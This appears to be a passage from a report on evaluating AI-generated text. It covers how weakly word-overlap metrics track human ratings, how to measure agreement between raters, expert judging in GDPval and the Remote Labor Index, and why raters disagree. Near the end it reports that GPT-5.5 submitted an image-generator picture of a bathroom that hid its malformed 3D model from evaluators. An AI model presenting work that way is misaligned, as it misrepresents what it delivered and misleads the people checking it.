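Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested metrics on casual Twitter conversations and on technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, which are fairly close to customer support. From each set they took 20 conversations, each with five possible replies: one picked at random, three from models and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate the replies were, and the researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the rest.

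On the Twitter set, the best metric, a version of BLEU that stops at word pairs, reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, and ROUGE reached 0.12. On the Ubuntu set, the researchers could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero. The test should have been easy, because the replies ranged from random to human-written. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the weak correlations, since the average ratings of two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95 on both sets.

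Each conversation had only one reference reply, so the metrics could give a sensible reply a low score for differing from it. In one example, a speaker suggests a movie, and the reference reply is to do something active instead. A model's reply that accepts and mentions a film about Turing is just as sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0. Trivial matches also accounted for much of the modest correlation on Twitter, which fell from 0.36 to 0.20 after the researchers removed punctuation and very common words.

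Word-overlap metrics also correlate weakly with human ratings of product text. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) studied systems that turn database entries about hotels and restaurants into sentences. Three crowdworkers rated each of 2,460 outputs for informativeness, naturalness and quality. None of the 21 metrics tested correlated even moderately with the ratings of single outputs. The highest correlation for a word-based metric was 0.30, for a version of BLEU that counts only single words. Sentence length alone reached 0.33 in the same setting. One system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello" where the reference was "the donatello has internet". The raters gave this output a median score of 6 out of 6, while the word-overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4.

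Novikova and colleagues also found that word-based metrics matched human ratings better on outputs that raters considered uninformative, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with at most 0.2 on the others. So metrics can help developers find breakdowns, such as an output that repeats "i but i but". But low ratings made up no more than 7% of the data on any criterion, and current models rarely break down in this way. Companies mostly need to tell good replies from passable ones, and the metrics did worst at this.

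The same researchers consider metrics reliable at system level, but their evidence for this is weak. They compared two systems on each of three datasets, and each time the system with more word overlap also had the higher informativeness rating. Agreement on all three datasets would happen by chance one time in eight.

Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) provides much more evidence, collecting 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter borrowed a scale from medicine, where researchers ask whether a convenient measure, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, predicts how long the patient lives. On that scale, a correlation of 0.70 is medium and 0.85 is high. Only system-level correlations for translation were mostly medium or high. Correlations were poor for single translations, and for other generated text they were poor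 for both whole systems and single texts.

Even for translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied widely, from 0.12 to 0.90 across ten annual competitions on German-to-English news. A company therefore can't assume that a high correlation on one set of systems will carry over to its own. Reiter accepts BLEU as a quick check while developers build a translation system, but not as the main evidence that a system works or as a way to judge single texts.

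Reiter also complains that none of the papers used evaluations by real users in their ordinary work. Only one compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task, and all its correlations were low or negative. The rest compared BLEU with opinions that people gave in artificial settings.

For summaries, the standard comparison is *SummEval* by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020). Three experts rated 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each article had 11 reference summaries, far more than most companies could afford to write. The table gives system-level correlations with these ratings (Kendall's tau) for three metrics and two crude measurements of the summary.

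| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (combined) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Length of summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

ROUGE-1's 0.25 for coherence means that it put about 63% of pairs of systems in the same order as the experts did. Its score for consistency is higher, but simply measuring the length of the passages that a summary copied from the article scored higher still, without any reference summaries. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that word overlap tracked consistency because most of these models copied heavily, and copied sentences are rarely false. The result might not hold for a model that rewrites a contract in its own words, the case in which a company most needs to catch errors.

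The news site's own summaries, which were one of the references, were also mediocre. Experts rated them 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for the article's first three sentences. Some of the site's summaries contained links and teasers for other stories. A model that wrote better summaries could lose points for differing from them.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work gives little reason to revise this conclusion about word overlap. Mei and colleagues (2026) assume, without testing it, that automated metrics work poorly on long texts. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, puts BERTScore's usual correlation with human labels on open-ended text at 0.40 to 0.60, below the range for model judges. Both ranges are approximate, come from earlier studies, and vary a great deal by task.

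Huang and colleagues tested BERTScore on financial text. They took sentences from company filings, news and social media and changed only the numbers. In the first test, the metric had to score the version with the number closest to the original above the version with the number furthest from it. It did so in 92% of cases when the changes were random and in 83% when they followed rules, such as multiplying by ten or shifting a date. BERTScore therefore reacts to changes in numbers, but its score can change very little. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" scored 0.97 against the same sentence with 20%.

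In the second test, the metric had to give the higher score to whichever of two different sentences had changed less. Accuracy fell to 67% for random changes and to 48%, about chance, for rule-based ones. A version of BERT trained on financial documents did no better. However, the researchers measured change by the bare number, reading both "15%" and "15M" as 15. On that measure, going from $15 million to $18 million is a smaller change than going from $100 to $110. It is hard to see why a good metric should score them that way, so the first test is fairer.

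Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) defend a different kind of metric in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their OmniScore models are small networks that only output scores for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. They learned from more than half a million texts graded by a large language model. They cost little to run and are reliable in the sense that they always give the same text the same score.

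Their validity is less clear. On 8,617 human-rated items, including answers, summaries, headlines and translations, the best OmniScore model was off by an average of 0.78 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.92 and 1.01 for two general-purpose Gemini models. Alam and colleagues conclude that small trained metrics are a practical alternative to large models. But the human ratings averaged 4.33, so a program that gave every text a 5 would have been off by only 0.67. When ratings are this close to the top of the scale, a small average error does not show that a metric can distinguish good texts from bad ones.

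### When a metric and a rater disagree

Most of these studies treat human ratings as the standard, so a low correlation shows only that the metric and the ratings differ. For Draft A, we can tell which is wrong by checking the refund rule. Huang and colleagues' sentences can likewise be checked against the numbers, with no rater involved. These cases are evidence against the metrics regardless of how reliable raters are.

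There is no such rule for judging coherence and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate the same summaries as their three experts, with the same instructions, and the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. A metric that closely matched one group would have matched the other poorly, so the researchers had to choose the experts as the reference before they could say how good any metric was. The evidence that BLEU and ROUGE are weak substitutes for human judgement doesn't show that the human ratings are any good.

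## How far human raters agree

When two bank employees read the same reply and only one would send it, either someone has made a mistake or they are applying different standards. In both cases, the verdict depends on whom the bank asked. Evaluators therefore often have several people judge the same outputs and report how closely they agree. These figures are easy to misread because they depend on the outputs as well as the raters, so 94% agreement on one set of outputs can be weaker evidence of careful judgement than 71% on another.

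### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs that two raters judge the same way. If two employees each read the same 100 replies and decide whether the bank may send them, their percentage agreement is the share of replies on which they make the same decision.

| | Second employee: send | Second employee: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee: send | 85 | 5 | 90 |
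| First employee: reject | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 replies: both approve 85 and both reject 5. But each rater approves 90% of replies, so they would often agree even without reading them. Two people who approved 90% of replies at random would both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far raters get beyond that:

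κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two employees, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, so their agreement is 44% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative kappa means worse. If each had approved half the replies and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

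Kappa changes with the mix of good and bad replies, even when the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose two employees each approve 95% of good replies and reject 90% of bad ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If half the replies are bad, the employees agree on 86% of all replies and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are bad, they agree on 90% of all replies, but kappa drops to 0.23.

The low kappa reflects a real problem, though some statisticians regard it as a defect of the measure because the employees are equally skilled in both cases. When only 2% of replies are bad, about 73% of the replies that an employee rejects are good, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a reply is bad. A company that wants to measure its raters' skill should test them on a set with plenty of bad outputs, as the bank does by mixing fifty altered replies with fifty true ones.

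### Rating scales and larger groups of raters

The basic kappa treats any two different answers as equally far apart. This is fine for "send" and "reject" but not for a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 and a 5 are nearly the same judgement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha does something similar by comparing amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

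Researchers calculate the disagreement expected by chance by pooling all the raters' answers and pairing them at random. They also choose how to measure the distance between two answers. For yes-or-no questions, every difference counts as 1, and alpha is close to kappa (0.45 for the two employees). For a five-point scale, they often square the difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

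Krippendorff's alpha can vary a great deal depending on how it measures disagreement. If one rater scores four replies 5, 4, 2 and 1, and another scores them 4, 4, 1 and 2, they match exactly on only one reply. Alpha is 0.09 if the scores are treated as unordered labels, but 0.84 with squared distances, because both raters score the first two replies high and the last two low.

Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. That suits most company projects, where each output goes to whichever few people are free.

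Two raters' scores can correlate perfectly without ever agreeing, as when a strict rater always scores one point below a generous colleague. Kappa and alpha count that gap as disagreement, while a correlation ignores it. The gap doesn't affect a ranking of five assistants, provided both raters score every reply. It matters if the bank sends only replies that score 4 or more, because the strict rater would then reject replies that the generous one would approve.

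### How unreliable ratings limit a metric's correlation

Disagreement among raters also limits how well any metric can appear to perform. One can think of a rating as having two parts, the score that many similar raters would give on average and an error peculiar to this rater on this occasion. Reliability, as a number, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the first part. A metric can't predict the errors, so they make the ratings more spread out without making them any more predictable. Errors in the metric's own scores do the same. If the two sets of errors are independent, the effect on a correlation is

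observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of metric)

The observed correlation between a metric and human ratings can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the true correlation can't exceed 1. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the metric always gives the same text the same score, so its reliability is 1. Even if the metric tracks quality perfectly, its correlation with the ratings will be only about √0.5, or 0.71.

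In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people used three criteria to rate model-written interpretations of other people's remarks. The reliability of a single person's ratings was between 0.492 and 0.545, so even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of at most 0.70 to 0.74 with one such rater.

Averaging several raters raises the limit. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), again assuming independent errors. With *r* = 0.5:

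| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Averaging ratings from several people makes them more reliable, and most of the gain comes from the first few people. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* found that averaged ratings were acceptably reliable even though single ratings were not.

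Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate what a correlation would be without the noise. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the patterns in people's and models' scores on psychological scales, divides the human correlations by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. With an observed correlation of 0.60, a perfectly reliable metric and ratings of reliability 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.85. If the researcher wrongly estimates the ratings' reliability at 0.3, the result is 1.10, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. The paper caps such values at 1 and warns that underestimating reliability inflates the corrected correlations.

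Word-overlap metrics remain poor predictors of human ratings even after correcting for the ratings' unreliability. The best word-based metric in Novikova and colleagues' study of hotel and restaurant descriptions had a correlation of 0.30 with ratings of single outputs. Even if those ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, the corrected correlation would be about 0.42.

A good metric can agree with a human rater more often than two raters agree with each other, although people often treat agreement between raters as the upper limit for a metric. If two raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of outputs, and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of outputs, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. A perfect metric would agree with each rater on 80%.

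Reliable ratings can still be a poor target, because any bias that all the raters share counts as part of the "true" score. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used the news summaries that Fabbri and colleagues had given to both experts and crowdworkers. One model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' ratings. Noise cannot plausibly explain the gap, because the crowdworkers' reliability would have to be a hundredth of the experts' for noise alone to reduce a correlation from 0.50 to 0.05, and Narayanan found that both groups' combined ratings were reliable. Using a judge model 64 times larger didn't close the gap, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups seem to have been rating different things,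 each fairly consistently.

### Expert comparisons in 44 occupations

Professional work is harder to rate than short replies. The largest published test in which raters judge professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives examples that include a price quote for medical equipment, a report on an insurance claim and an email answering a question about a government savings plan.

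Experts from the relevant occupation compared models' work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks. They saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled work, then ranked the work and justified their choice in writing. Each model did every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of its comparisons.

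To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number *H*. It is 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts on the same piece of work is

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts' verdicts score 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if one expert called a tie and the other had a preference. The average score was 70.8%. Because that average includes half credits, the experts gave identical verdicts at most 70.8% of the time, and probably less often.

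The paper doesn't correct this figure for chance, but a rough calculation is possible. Assume, purely for illustration, that experts prefer the model's work 40% of the time, call a tie 10% of the time and prefer the professional's work 50% of the time. If two experts gave verdicts at random in these proportions:

| Pair of verdicts | How often | Credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 42% | 1 | 0.42 |
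| A tie and a preference | 18% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Opposite preferences | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.51 |

Chance alone would give 51% agreement, so the corrected agreement is (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.40. This result depends on the assumed shares. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 the leading model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. With those shares, chance agreement would be 57%, and the corrected agreement would be only 0.32 if raters still agreed 70.8% of the time. However, the 70.8% comes from experts judging earlier models, and agreement on newer ones may differ.

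Patwardhan and colleagues explain that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because the experts' verdicts are ordered. This is a fair objection to basic kappa, which counts a tie against a win as the same amount of disagreement as a loss against a win. But weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores. The usual linear weights for a three-step scale give exactly the credits in the table, so the 0.40 is what a linearly weighted kappa would be if every expert used the assumed shares. Alpha would suit the data better still, because different experts judged different tasks.

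With a corrected agreement of 0.40, experts can still choose opposite winners often. If experts call a tie 10% of the time, one expert will call a tie while the other picks a winner in at most 20% of pairs. An average of 70.8% then means that they chose opposite winners in between 19% and 29% of pairs.

Experts also disagreed in a second round of judging. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. The options included disagreeing with the original grader, so the new experts probably knew the first verdict. Some may have been reluctant to overturn it, in which case 23% understates how often they disagreed.

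Experts agreed most about the weaker models. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, this is because these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. A low win rate alone would raise percentage agreement, even if the experts judged no more carefully. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two experts who each independently picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. For GPT-5, which won 39.0%, they would agree on 52%.

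The difficulty of telling good work apart probably matters too. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often failed to repeat their own slight preferences, so two experts are unlikely to agree consistently about work of nearly equal quality. Agreement should then fall as models approach professional quality, even if the experts are just as careful. Low agreement is therefore weaker evidence of bad judging when the pieces are nearly equal than when they differ widely in quality.

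The comparisons may not have been fully blind either. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the style alone, and they warn that experts may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Recognising a model's work would raise agreement if most experts had a low opinion of AI, because it would push their verdicts in the same direction, but would lower agreement if their opinions differed. Brand and Burnham raise the related doubt that the published method does not explain how experts were steered towards a customer's view rather than superficial features.

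The overall win rates are still useful despite this disagreement. If 0.40 is treated as the reliability of a single expert, which is only roughly right, the average of three experts has a reliability of about 0.67. Over 1,980 comparisons, disagreements that favour neither side largely cancel out. A company could therefore learn much more from a model's overall win rate than from one expert's verdict on one report.

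The experts' 70.8% agreement with each other is also too low a target for an automated grader. If there were no ties and the experts made independent errors at the same rate, that figure would mean each expert was right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with them on about 82% of comparisons, while OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them on 65.7%.

### Pass or fail on freelance projects

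The Remote Labor Index reports much higher agreement on a simpler question, whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work on a freelance project. Evaluators give different grades to work that matches the professional's and work that exceeds it, but both count as a pass. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement among evaluators and describe the process as highly reliable.

At the time, though, the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects, or 6 out of 240. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of projects at random, they would both fail 95.06% of the projects and both pass 0.06%. They would therefore agree about 95% of the time, slightly more than the real evaluators did. This example doesn't estimate how the real evaluators behaved, but it means that the 94.4% agreement rate alone is almost no evidence that they could recognise acceptable work.

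The illustration is a little unfair to the evaluators, because 2.5% is the pass rate after majority voting. When one evaluator passes a project and two fail it, the project counts as a fail. Individual evaluators may therefore have passed more than 2.5% of projects, which would lower the agreement expected by chance.

How much this helps depends on what the 94.4% measures, and the paper's account of its evaluation gives no formula. It could be the share of pairs of evaluators who agreed, the share of projects on which all three agreed, or the share of votes that matched the majority. If it is the share of pairs, 8.4% of projects had a split vote, because 5.6% of pairs disagreed and each two-to-one split contains two disagreeing pairs out of three. If the majority passed 2.5% of projects, then in most of those splits only one evaluator passed the project. Individual evaluators would then have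 passed between 3.6% and 5.3% of projects, and agreement corrected for chance would be between 0.20 and 0.44. These figures are also illustrative, and calculating the actual agreement would require a table of counts like the one for the bank's two employees.

The researchers also revised their instructions and checked evaluators' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. The final instructions produced the 94.4% figure. An agreement target like this is sensible when passes and fails are about equally common, but when nearly every project fails, evaluators can meet it by failing all of them.

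Better evidence for the verdicts comes from what the evaluators saw and from the researchers' own checks. Many failures were obvious. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and about 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Evaluators probably agreed about such work because they could see what was wrong with it, rather than by guessing.

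Mazeika and colleagues also reviewed every case in which an evaluator had rated an agent's work as good as the professional's or better. This check matters when passes are rare. If each evaluator wrongly passed 10% of bad work, independently of the others, a majority of three would wrongly pass 2.8% of it, which is more than the best agent's score.

The researchers also ran a smaller check for good work that evaluators had wrongly failed. Two of them judged agents' work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found no such mistakes. They calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5.8%. If 5.8% of the failed work was really acceptable, the best agent's true pass rate was about 8%, more than three times the reported figure. The check supports the general conclusion that agents failed most projects, but it doesn't establish the exact score.

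### Comparing two agents' work

To rank the agents, evaluators also compared two agents' work on the same project. They said which was closer to acceptable and which was better overall, with "equal" as an option for both questions, and the researchers combined the two answers into one preference. Pairs of evaluators reached the same result 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three possible results at random. They chose opposite winners in 5.9% of cases.

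Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evaluators almost always agree about which of two pieces of work is better. But in 37.2% of cases, one evaluator saw a difference and the other did not. Letting raters call two pieces of work equal makes contradictions less likely. When both evaluators picked a winner, they contradicted each other at least 9% of the time, and more often if many of the matching verdicts were ties.

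Applying the *GDPval* formula to these figures gives 0.569 + 0.5 × 0.372, or about 75.5%. If the three results were equally common, chance agreement would be 55.6% on the same formula, and the corrected agreement would be 0.45. If half the results were ties, the corrected agreement would be about 0.35. After correcting for chance, the two studies look similar, with agreement of about 0.3 to 0.45 when raters compare one piece of complex work with another. The 94.4% figure is so much higher mainly because most of the answers were the same.

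### Agreement as the agents improve

Pass rates on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a large jump in July 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the best score had reached 41.3% by November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2, and that three other recent models scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

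As passes become more common, evaluators agree less often by chance, so a high agreement rate is more informative. The table assumes that individual evaluators pass each agent's work at a rate equal to its score, and shows what 94.4% agreement would then mean.

| Pass rate | Agreement by chance | 94.4% after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95% | −0.15 |
| 15.8% | 73% | 0.79 |
| 41.3% | 52% | 0.88 |

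Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, but nearly everything failed in that round, so the figure is less impressive than the same agreement about Fable 5.2's work would be. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the project's public leaderboard, still showed this figure in July 2026 beside a top score of 15.8%. Neither the Center for AI Safety's update nor Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 gives an agreement figure for the newer ratings. Brand and Burnham add that the number of evaluators in later rounds is unstated.

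Agreement among evaluators has probably fallen. Mazeika and colleagues expected it to drop as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. The newer work seems harder to judge. One project requires a new design for an engagement ring. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's version much better than earlier attempts, but noticed on closer examination that the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. A hurried evaluator could easily miss this flaw and accept a design that a jeweller might reject.

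Reviewing every pass has also become much more work. It was practical in the first round because there were so few passes. A score of 41.3% means about 99 passes for a single agent, compared with 6 for the best agent in 2025. If the reviewers check only a sample, more of the score will depend on the evaluators' unreviewed verdicts.

Evaluators can also agree on a pass because they all missed the same fault. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was malformed and had no surface textures. Three evaluators who looked only at the picture might all have passed the work, because the fault was visible only in the 3D file.

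## Whose judgement counts, and when disagreement is not error

Raters sometimes disagree because they make mistakes, misunderstand the task or lack a fact about the case, so low agreement does not by itself show that quality is a matter of taste. A sceptic may still call human evaluation subjective when two competent people disagree about a reply and nobody can prove either of them wrong, on the grounds that their ratings reflect what they like rather than how good the reply is.

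### Four causes of disagreement

When two bank employees disagree about whether to send a reply, one of them may have skimmed it and missed a wrong date. Or the instruction to approve "good" replies may leave open whether a correct but curt one counts. The customer's message may also be ambiguous. If she wrote "It still hasn't arrived", she could mean her refund or her new card, and the reply may fit only one. Finally, both employees may have read carefully and understood everything, but disagree about whether warmth matters more than brevity.

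Disagreement between raters supports the claim that quality is subjective only when the raters want different things. Other disagreements can be resolved. A careless rater would admit the mistake on a second look, better instructions can settle what "good" covers, and a customer who wrote an ambiguous message knows whether she meant the refund or the card. Even raters with different priorities usually share some standards. An employee who likes warm replies and one who likes brief replies would both reject a reply with the wrong deadline.

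The causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the rater, and notes that an ambiguous text may divide raters according to the groups they belong to.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why raters disagree, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of chatbot replies in which several people judged each pair. Raters preferred different replies in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and noted every plausible cause. The most common was how much detail people wanted, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Requests with more than one reasonable reading came to 20% and 22%, and errors that some raters may have missed or taken less seriously came to 14%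 and 24%.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects raters' preferences rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the texts, because the raters had not explained their choices. A rater who picks the shorter reply may like brevity, or may not have finished reading the longer one.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the ratings.

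| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Clearer instructions | Where raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes the verdict | Help little | Throughout, even on obvious cases |
| Unclear instructions | May repeat the verdict | Help a lot | On cases the instructions don't settle |
| Ambiguous case | May go either way | Help less than facts about the case | On the same few cases |
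| Different wants | Repeats the verdict | Can hide the difference | Between the same people or groups |

Asking the same rater twice is a simple test for carelessness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model responses were, and much later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. They were highly consistent with themselves, but agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37 (Krippendorff's alpha). Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement. The raters more likely had different but stable ideas of what makes two responses similar.

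When a rater does change a verdict, the reason is harder to identify. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry who scored machine-written business proposals on six criteria, such as technical validity and market size. About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The paper doesn't report how many scores were compared, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts revise their standards as they gain experience, but ordinary inconsistency would also produce small changes in both directions.

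In their main experiment, the researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores by giving it instructions or examples, training it further, or editing it directly. The best method for each expert matched their exact score 23% to 46% of the time. When the researchers added the expert's own written criteria to the edits, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for one. The experts may rely on knowledge that they can't easily put into words, or their written criteria may be a tidied version of how they actually judge. Either would be a problem for a company that builds its rubric by asking experts how they decide.

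Lin and colleagues conclude that experts can apply different but reasonable standards. That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it because it compares each expert with a model, not with the other experts. They also treat low accuracy on some criteria as a sign that those criteria are more subjective. Average accuracy on innovativeness was 4.1%, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 24 steps. The model probably scored innovativeness consistently too high or too low, which would reveal little about how subjective that criterion is.

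Asking raters for reasons separates mistakes from considered differences more directly. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's explanations with the names removed and marked whether each made sense. They rejected about 11% of their own explanations. Keeping only the labels that their own raters still supported raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50.

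Some of the disagreement was error, but much of it remained. This division isn't exact, because people who read their colleagues' explanations may have been persuaded of a new view rather than noticing a mistake of their own. The researchers had also chosen items that earlier raters disagreed about. The bank could use the same procedure by having employees give a reason for each verdict and review a sample of the reasons a month later.

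Evaluators can test their instructions by rewriting them and checking whether agreement changes. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people the same 200 Twitter posts. Twenty said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their agreement was 0.20 (Fleiss' kappa). Another twenty applied detailed guidelines on hate speech and reached 0.78. The last twenty had only a short definition and reached 0.15, apparently because they relied on their own views.

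The 0.78 is evidence that people can follow a shared rule, but they may not share an opinion, because a person can apply a guideline correctly and still think it is wrong. The figure therefore doesn't establish that vague instructions caused most of the disagreement. For refund deadlines, the bank only needs people to follow the rule, because it has a policy. On tone, detailed guidelines might raise agreement merely by making everyone apply the taste of whoever wrote them.

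Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they push people into answers they may not believe. Under one set of guidelines they cite, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos of the capital counted as placing her in the capital, though one clear reading is that she has left it.

All these causes may be present in a single study. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 students labelled the sentences of 22 TED talks, with two students to a talk. The students decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it conveyed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. Agreement averaged 0.38 on the first decision and about 0.2 on the three categories.

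The researchers attribute some disagreements to tiredness, as when one student saw no evaluation in "we got really badly lost". They trace others to their own guidelines, which didn't say whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. Some sentences can also be read two ways. One student took "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of the years, and the other took it as a judgement of people. But the researchers admit they didn't know which part of a sentence the students had focused on, so they were guessing when they blamed tiredness.

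Agreement also proved a poor guide to accuracy. The students who labelled the entertainment talks agreed with each other unusually well, but when the researchers added a senior linguist's labels, agreement on those talks was among the lowest. The study treats the linguist's labels as the gold standard, although they are one person's judgements.

### Disagreement as information

If annotators disagree for reasons worth knowing, averaging their labels discards evidence. Aroyo and Welty asked people which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses "treats". They disagreed about a sentence saying that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. That sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't say so. A majority label would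 make the two sentences look equally clear.

If the bank's raters disagree about a reply, that may be a sign that the customer's message was unclear and that the assistant should have asked what she meant. But it takes many raters to see such patterns reliably. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the spread of answers became stable at about 15 people per sentence.

Majority votes can also produce inconsistent labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two posts containing the same offensive phrase can receive opposite labels if different groups of raters judge them. They trained a model to predict each rater's label separately and took the majority only at the end. On 27,665 social media posts, this method predicted the human majority slightly better than training on majority labels did (59.5 against 57.3 on a combined measure of missed cases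 and false alarms). It did better on two of six emotion-labelling tasks and worse on the other four. A clearer gain was that its predicted votes varied more on items where human raters had disagreed more.

An outvoted rater may be the best-informed one. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that a rater whose scores are far from the average is statistically biased, but the average may itself be prejudiced if that rater belongs to the affected community and knows more about the case. The young woman who found a training chatbot patronising, when its developers had not, would have been outvoted. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), reviewing research from 2020 to 2025, use the term "consensus trap" for treating such differences as noise.

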